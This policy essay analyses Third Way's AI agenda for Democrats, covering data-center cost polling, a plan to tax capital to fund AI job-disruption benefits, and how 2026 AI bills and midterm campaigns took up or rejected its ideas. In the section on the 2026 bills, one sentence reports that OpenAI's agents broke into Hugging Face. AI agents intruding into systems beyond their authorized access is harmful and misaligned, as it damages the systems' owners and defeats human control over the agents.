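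Third Way's preferred policy is more popular than a moratorium when pollsters offer both. In ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey for an advocacy group, 57 percent preferred clear rules on transparency, community input and bills, while 23 percent preferred a moratorium. In the same survey, 78 percent favored making companies pay for the grid upgrades they need. Chalfant (2026) likewise reports in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that companies can weaken support for statewide moratoriums by committing to cover electricity costs and reduce environmental harm.

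These results are compatible because many voters would accept a ban if it were the only option but would rather have companies pay. A moderate Democrat can reasonably campaign on Third Way's policy, but shouldn't assume that a moratorium is unpopular. Voters may also doubt voluntary promises like those from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which Hsie and Whittaker list as a new approach. In a May poll for the Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), 61 percent wanted Congress to make an industry pledge binding, and 15 percent thought the voluntary version was enough.

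### The AI Disruption Plan

In May 2026 Horwitz and Moller applied a similar principle to jobs, proposing that the people who profit most from AI pay for the disruption it causes. Their plan would use taxes on capital to fund training and to support workers who lose their jobs.

Every public school would teach students to use AI tools and understand their limits, with federal money for teachers' salaries and computers. Each state would get a "Flagship Apprenticeship University" to bring employers and educators together and expand apprenticeships, since only about a third of American workers have a college degree. The evidence favors apprenticeships over general retraining. Tawil (2026) reports in *The AI Labor Debate*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that the benefits of one large US retraining program faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. In its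 June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) calls the record of government retraining mixed but cites significant income gains from short programs tied to particular employers and industries.

Horwitz and Moller want a national minimum for unemployment insurance, which now varies widely by state. More workers would qualify, and benefits would expand automatically when layoffs rose. Anthropic reads the research as supporting longer benefits in bad times. During the Great Recession and the pandemic, longer benefits helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage people from looking for work.

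The plan would also create federal wage insurance, temporary payments that replace part of the pay lost when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If the program covered half the gap, a worker who went from an $80,000 job to a $60,000 one would receive $10,000 a year. Horwitz and Moller set no percentage, age limit or duration. They would limit payments to losses caused by AI, which officials would often struggle to identify because companies cut jobs for several reasons at once. Anthropic's version covers displaced workers whatever the cause.

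Anthropic cites American research suggesting that wage insurance raises employment enough to pay for itself, by reducing spending on unemployment benefits and increasing income tax receipts, but says that results from Canada and Germany are less encouraging. Tawil recommends starting with pilot programs, which seems better while the results conflict.

### Taxing investment income

Most capital gains and dividends are taxed at lower rates than wages. Horwitz and Moller would tax them more like wages, but on a separate schedule with its own standard deduction. A standard deduction is the amount a household can earn before it owes income tax. Their example compares two married couples who each earn $100,000 in wages. One couple also has $10,000 of investment income, and the other has $1 million.

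The comparison with present law below uses the 2025 federal rates because the $31,500 deduction in Horwitz and Moller's example is from that year. It assumes all the investment income qualifies for the lower rates. Horwitz and Moller don't specify their new brackets, so the last row uses the 2025 wage brackets.

| | Couple with $10,000 of investment income | Couple with $1 million of investment income |
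|---|---|---|
| Taxable wages, now and under the plan | $68,500 | $68,500 |
| Taxable investment income under the plan | $0 | $968,500 |
| Tax on investment income now | $0 | about $169,000 |
| Tax on investment income under the plan | $0 | about $282,000 |

The wealthier couple would pay roughly $113,000 more. (These figures leave out a separate 3.8 percent tax on investment income, which adds about $32,000 to that couple's bill now and presumably would under the plan.) The other couple would gain nothing, because couples with taxable income below $96,700 already pay no tax on long-term gains. The new deduction would help people who earn more. A couple with $200,000 in wages and $31,500 in long-term gains would save $4,725. Much of the deduction's value would go to well-paid households, although Third Way presents it as protection for households with modest investments.

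Horwitz and Moller would also end stepped-up basis. If an investor buys shares for $1 million and dies when they are worth $10 million, the heirs can sell them for $10 million and owe no tax on the gain. Under "carryover basis," which Horwitz and Moller mention as a replacement, the gain would be measured from the original $1 million price, so the heirs would owe tax on $9 million when they sold. Heirs who never sell would never pay, so carryover basis falls short of the stated aim of taxing large fortunes at least once. The plan also doesn't tax gains before a sale, so a technology founder could become a billionaire on paper and owe nothing on the increase.

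Horwitz and Moller estimate that the new schedule would raise about $40 billion a year, depending on the brackets. They cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate that carryover basis would raise more than $200 billion over a decade. The two estimates add up to about $60 billion a year, or $600 billion over ten years, but the changes would affect each other, so the actual total could differ.

They don't estimate what any of the spending would cost, so readers can't tell whether the taxes would cover it, and in a severe downturn the taxes probably wouldn't. The US labor force is roughly 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 5 to 10 percent would put about 8.5 million more people out of work. Sixty billion dollars would give each of them about $135 a week, with nothing left for schools, apprenticeships or wage insurance. Employers' payroll taxes already fund unemployment insurance,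 and the plan would update those too, but it doesn't estimate how much that would raise.

### If the jobs don't come back

Horwitz and Moller write that "no one really knows" what AI will do to jobs, but they also predict that it will "almost certainly" follow the pattern of electricity, computers and the internet, which disrupted industries without causing permanent mass unemployment. Most of the benefits they propose depend on that prediction, because they support people who are moving to another job.

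Tawil sorts the debate into three views. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labor within about a decade, the "patient" expect change to take several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it eliminates. Third Way's plan fits either of the last two. Its account of history is incomplete, however, because even when total employment recovered, the loss could be permanent for the people whose jobs disappeared. After the mechanical loom spread in the 19th century, wages and employment in weaving fell sharply. Tawil also notes that telephone operators displaced in the 1930s struggled to find new work.

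Some tests of ability support the alarmed. Tawil describes one that OpenAI built from workplace tasks written by experienced professionals. Expert judges rated the answers of GPT 5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than those of human workers 83 percent of the time. But the patient also argue that unreliable results and the slow work of reorganizing companies will delay adoption, and a high score on a test of ability doesn't rule that out.

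Tawil cites a Stanford study that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, though other researchers dispute AI's effect on jobs so far. If the finding is right, Third Way's benefits are poorly targeted. Its wage insurance is for older workers and its unemployment reforms are for people who have lost a job, so neither would help a graduate who can't get hired and has no previous wage to insure. Apprenticeships might help. For a deep downturn, Anthropic proposes monthly payments that would also cover new entrants who can't find work.

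Anthropic gives more weight to permanent job loss in its framework. It distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in demand for human labor, and ties its proposals to the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, it favors wage insurance, training grants and investment accounts for all Americans. At around 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits and back rules to slow how quickly companies displace workers. If unemployment exceeds historical peaks, it expects a large share of the workforce to need lasting income support, and lists universal basic income among the options to study. Anthropic says retraining and job matching "may fail to deliver a stable, full-employment equilibrium" if AI can replace most human labor.

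Anthropic has a commercial interest in being seen as able to build such a technology, and it hasn't shown that this will happen. But the uncertainty that Horwitz and Moller acknowledge is a reason to prepare for it. Their plan includes automatic triggers for longer unemployment benefits, but it has no provision for what follows if those benefits run out and employers still aren't hiring. Wage insurance pays only people who have found another job.

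Their taxes would work better than their benefits in that case. The United States taxes labor more heavily than capital, so government revenue would shrink as a share of the economy if income moved from workers to owners. Higher taxes on capital would recover some of that revenue, and would raise more as investment income grew. Congress would still need a way to get the money to people who have no job to retrain for.

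## What influence the proposals have had on Democrats

The taxes Horwitz and Moller propose, like most of Third Way's AI program, would have to pass Congress. Third Way has had Democrats' attention at times, and many Democrats share its views, but neither fact shows that it changed what any of them did. The best evidence of influence would be a lawmaker who credits Third Way, or a distinctive idea that appears first in one of its memos and later in a bill. For example, it would be easy to trace a law creating "Flagship Apprenticeship Universities" to Horwitz and Moller, but not general support for apprenticeships.

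### Press coverage and a hearing

Third Way is good at getting its AI work into the Washington press. Semafor was first to report the July 2025 agenda, and The Hill was first to report the jobs plan in May 2026. The Hill's *Third Way offers game plan for AI job disruption* (2026) presented the plan alongside two conflicting predictions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Sam Altman of OpenAI thought "jobs doomerism" was probably wrong in the long run. E&E News covered the electricity memo on the day it came out. The memo doesn't name a party, but Third Way told E&E reporters Acharya and Portuondo that its recommendations were "absolutely" aimed at moderate Democrats.

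Semafor's exclusive on the agenda is weak evidence of its importance, since giving one outlet a story first is a common way to get coverage. In that story, Sexton told Jones that the agenda would give Democrats "the tools to work with industry," and that agreement between the parties on deepfake pornography and synthetic child abuse material could lead to a series of laws. More than 80 labor, civil rights and other groups issued their own answer to Trump's plan, but it was six sentences long and offered no specific policies.

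Third Way's clearest access to Congress came on November 18, 2025, when its director of technology policy testified before the Joint Economic Committee. The committee has members from both chambers and parties, but it studies the economy and doesn't write legislation. In *Testimony of Ruth Whittaker*, Whittaker (2025) urged Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would make permanent a national program that gives researchers data and computing power. The bill already existed, so Third Way was supporting an idea from Congress rather than offering its own. She also asked the Labor Department to collect more data on how employers adopt AI, and the government to help small companies claim research tax credits, which fewer than 30 percent of eligible businesses had used in previous years.

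AI is still a minor part of Third Way's public image. In November 2026, the four news stories featured on its *About* page concerned immigration, its economic platform, the Supreme Court and the Democratic Party's turn to the left. Third Way released the platform, a 20-point agenda called "A New Economic Bargain," on September 3 as the first product of its campaign against democratic socialists. Two weeks earlier, Axios had argued in *The Democratic establishment's ideas deficit* (2026) that establishment Democrats were clear about what they opposed but had made little case for anything else.

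The platform didn't satisfy progressives. The New Republic called it "a master class in nibbling around the edges," and The American Prospect (2026) called some of its ideas "pretty good" but found the platform strikingly unoriginal.

### Moderates who already agreed

The New Democrat Coalition, a group of 114 center-left House members, is the most natural audience for Third Way's AI work. The Coalition released its own AI agenda on July 24, 2025, one day after Third Way published one. Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025) described the Coalition's agenda as an alternative roadmap for regulation and competition while Republicans controlled Washington.

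The New Democrat Coalition's *Innovation Agenda* opposes licensing mandates for AI developers and any new rules that would increase the largest companies' advantage over smaller ones. It also calls for more skilled immigration, fewer tariffs, more research money and faster permits for the power grid. Third Way had published much the same proposals only the day before, so the congressional working group is unlikely to have based its seven-page platform on them. The *Innovation Agenda* cites two other think tanks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, for figures on China's technological progress, but it doesn't cite Third Way.

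The Coalition preferred punishing misuse of AI to regulating how companies build it, but it would consider case-by-case rules for models that might be inherently dangerous, such as artificial general intelligence. Third Way's later work resembles that exception, with Sexton proposing mandatory vetting for the most powerful models a year later.

Representative Sam Liccardo, who led the working group, represents part of Silicon Valley. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, Liccardo (2026) made nearly the same argument about China as Sexton had, that regulation won't stop AI and that slowing it down would let China write the rules. He also rejected Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centers, seven weeks before Hsie and Whittaker did. He instead wanted a single permitting process to speed up approval for companies that build their own small power grids or pay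 for the grid improvements they need. Liccardo doesn't mention Third Way, and someone with his constituents could easily have reached these views without it.

The Coalition's work on data centers also came before Third Way's. On March 19, 2026, 14 of its members wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its energy subcommittee, asking them to direct the Energy Department to produce a national data center plan within 18 months (New Democrat Coalition, 2026). The plan would cover electricity demand, consumer costs and the need for new transmission lines. Hsie and Whittaker published their memo 13 days later. It overlaps with the letter on grid planning and consumer costs, but the published memo came too late to be the letter's source.

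The idea that data centers should pay for themselves is even older. Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia in November 2025 after promising to make them "pay their own way," according to The Nation (2025). Democrats in Georgia won two seats on the state's utility commission the same month, partly by attacking "sweetheart deals" for technology companies. The New Democrat Coalition later added a requirement that data centers pay for their own energy to its governing agenda, according to its summary, *New Dems Release Governing Agenda*. By then, holding this position distinguished almost no one, since politicians in both parties, and the White House, wanted technology companies to keep these costs off consumers' bills, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash*.

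Third Way could still have influenced the Coalition privately, through briefings or early drafts. The two groups know each other. The New Democrat Coalition's *New Dem Members Discuss the American Promise and a Winning Economic Message* describes a Coalition conference where Third Way's Lanae Erickson joined a panel on how to talk about the cost of living. Representative Greg Landsman, who had signed the data center letter, introduced the panel. Impact Research, the firm that conducted Third Way's data center poll, presented polling at the same event. People who meet at such events can pick up ideas from each other, and their published documents won't show who had them first.

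### The 2026 bills

Legislation is a harder test of Third Way's influence, because lawmakers have to choose between positions that a platform can combine. Third Way wants Congress to set safety standards for AI developers and then override state laws on the same subject. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which proposes a version of this approach. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, the bill would for three years override state laws aimed at the development of AI models. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people sell and use AI.

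Two days earlier, in Third Way's response to Trump's order on AI security, Whittaker had asked for a federal framework but hadn't endorsed a bill. In August, Sexton criticized the Obernolte-Trahan draft as too weak on dangerous models.

Other Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer wrote that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." The three weren't known as opponents of the industry. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) reported that when Democratic leaders put them in charge of the party's House AI commission, advocacy groups objected that they had deep ties to Big Tech.

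Foushee's position is especially awkward for Third Way. In the New Democrat Coalition's *New Dems Release Innovation Agenda to Unleash American Potential* (2025), she endorsed the agenda as head of the Coalition's AI task force and praised its support for federal transparency standards. The agenda also called for "uniform federal standards" on privacy and consumer safety. By June 2026, WLF reports, she was denouncing "any and all efforts" to preempt the states. If moderates like her won't accept a three-year override, Third Way will struggle to find Democratic votes for a permanent one.

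Trahan's own legislation has moved in the same direction. Preemption had already brought her "significant pushback," Roll Call reported in its story on the June draft. By December she was sponsoring a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do the same. All three, none of which had become law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

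| | Decision on dangerous models | State laws on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Third Way | Government can block release after mandatory vetting | Congress overrides them once it sets federal standards |
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | No one has to decide before release | Congress overrides those on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Government can block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws remain |
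| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing advanced models | Stronger state laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act | Government can block models and places evaluators inside companies | Stronger state laws remain |

The dates are consistent with Third Way having influenced Democrats on vetting. Whittaker called for a government power to restrict releases in June, Sexton proposed a mandatory review in August, and the three December proposals all include a power to block models. Schiff's approval requirement is very close to what Sexton wanted. But the government took Claude Fable 5 offline in June, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Those events gave lawmakers other reasons to act, and they may also have moved Third Way, which had opposed most licensing only a year earlier. The December proposals also put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, although Sexton had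 worried about political interference at the department's existing testing center.

Democrats have moved away from Third Way on state AI laws. The December proposals would create the federal oversight that Third Way says must come before Congress ends the patchwork of state laws, but they would not guarantee that Congress then ends it.

### Rivals and the midterms

Sexton wrote the July 2025 agenda to give Democrats in Congress a vision for AI. Thirteen months later, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) found that the party had given "almost no directional guidance" on the subject. No group's agenda, including Third Way's, had become the party's position, and several groups were competing to supply one.

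Some Democrats wanted to fight the industry openly. As early as December 2025, The Bulwark's *Dems to America* concluded that the party's way forward was "to antagonize the tech industry" and support more regulation. Climate Power, a climate group that backs Democrats, later wrote a memo urging the party to use public anger over data centers against Trump. Its three principles were that technology companies should pay their own way, use clean energy and give communities a "real say." The first matches Third Way's policy, but Hsie and Whittaker would allow any power source that can compete on cost, not only clean energy. Climate Power also left room for debate over a temporary moratorium on building data centers, which Third Way opposes. It sent the memo to the party's national committee, its three main campaign committees for Congress and governorships, and likely presidential candidates.

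Goddard (2026), in *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate*, summarized a Politico report that strategists in three competitive House races had told Democratic candidates not to discuss AI regulation, for fear that technology groups would spend heavily against them. The next day, the progressive site Common Dreams (2026) attacked this advice in *'F*ck the Consultants'*, complaining that candidates were avoiding a popular cause because a few AI billionaires and companies could pay for attack ads. The complaint doesn't mention Third Way and fits it badly, since Sexton had called for mandatory vetting only a month before. Progressives have fairer grounds for objecting to Third Way's positions on AI than for accusing it of avoiding the subject.

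Perriello (2026), in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, made a similar objection while campaigning. Perriello, a former Democratic congressman from Virginia, compared laws that would override the states on AI to NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico that took effect in 1994 under Bill Clinton and that many Democrats blame for factory closures. He also saw a deep divide between how ordinary people and the powerful think about AI. Third Way would answer that it wants protections in place first. But NAFTA's supporters also promised help for displaced workers, so voters who remember that may want to see the protections working before they give anything up.

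Democrats then swept the November midterms, and some of their most surprising winners had rejected Third Way's advice on data centers. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas and Annie Andrews won a Senate seat in South Carolina after both ran on a moratorium. Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan while calling for a public "AI dividend" and a federal agency to regulate the most advanced models.

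These victories show that a Democrat can support a moratorium and still win in a conservative state. They don't prove that a moratorium gained anyone votes, because Democrats won almost everywhere that year, and Marwick herself also lists the cost of living, Trump's unpopularity and the war on Iran among the causes. The ballot measures are better evidence of what voters think about data centers, because people voted on the issue directly. Measures to curb them passed overwhelmingly around the country, which weakens Third Way's claim that support for a national moratorium was mostly confined to Washington.

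Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that wants limits on AI and data centers, spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who favored more regulation. On November 13 it announced a research project, with an initial budget of $1.1 million, on how to talk to voters about AI before the 2028 presidential election. Its co-founder Rob Flaherty told the Associated Press that "regulating technology is where the voters are" (*Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda*, ABC News, 2026). Third Way would agree with him about safety rules for powerful models. But Tomorrow Together can offer candidates campaign money on this issue, while Third Way's $15 million campaign is aimed at democratic socialists.

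### The case for a coalition with Republicans

In *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate, warns that Democrats could choose the wrong allies. He describes one possible alliance between progressives like Sanders and populist conservatives like Steve Bannon, who distrust the technology companies and would slow AI down. He prefers a coalition of pragmatic Democrats and Republicans who would speed up the use of AI in health care, education and transportation, make data centers pay their fair share of electricity costs, and fund research on AI safety. He points to Democratic Governors Maura Healey of Massachusetts and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan, who have resisted blanket opposition to data centers.

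Castro criticizes Third Way for not being ambitious enough. Its memo *Tech Realism* places the group between "Reckless Optimists," who oppose meaningful oversight, and "Reactionary Pessimists," who want to ban AI or pause it indefinitely. Castro accepts the memo's priorities of safety guardrails, consumer protection and help for workers, but thinks it leaves out what government should do to spread AI's benefits. He also wants government to help businesses adopt new technology and redesign jobs, so that workers move into more productive ones instead of only getting support after a layoff.

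Castro's criticism is unfair to Third Way's work overall. One part of the July 2025 agenda, *Implement*, is about putting AI to public use, and Whittaker asked Congress for research funding and shared computing power. The criticism is better supported on jobs, since Horwitz and Moller concentrate on training and benefits and say little about how companies could create better work.

His coalition, like Third Way, also faces the risk that a bill with standards strong enough for most Democrats will lose the Republicans it needs, especially if it leaves state laws alone. The June draft was a fair test of the bipartisan approach because three Democrats and three Republicans backed it, but the House Democrats' own AI commission refused to support it. Axios's *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) also reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.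 Electricity costs are a more promising place to start, because both parties already want the companies to pay.
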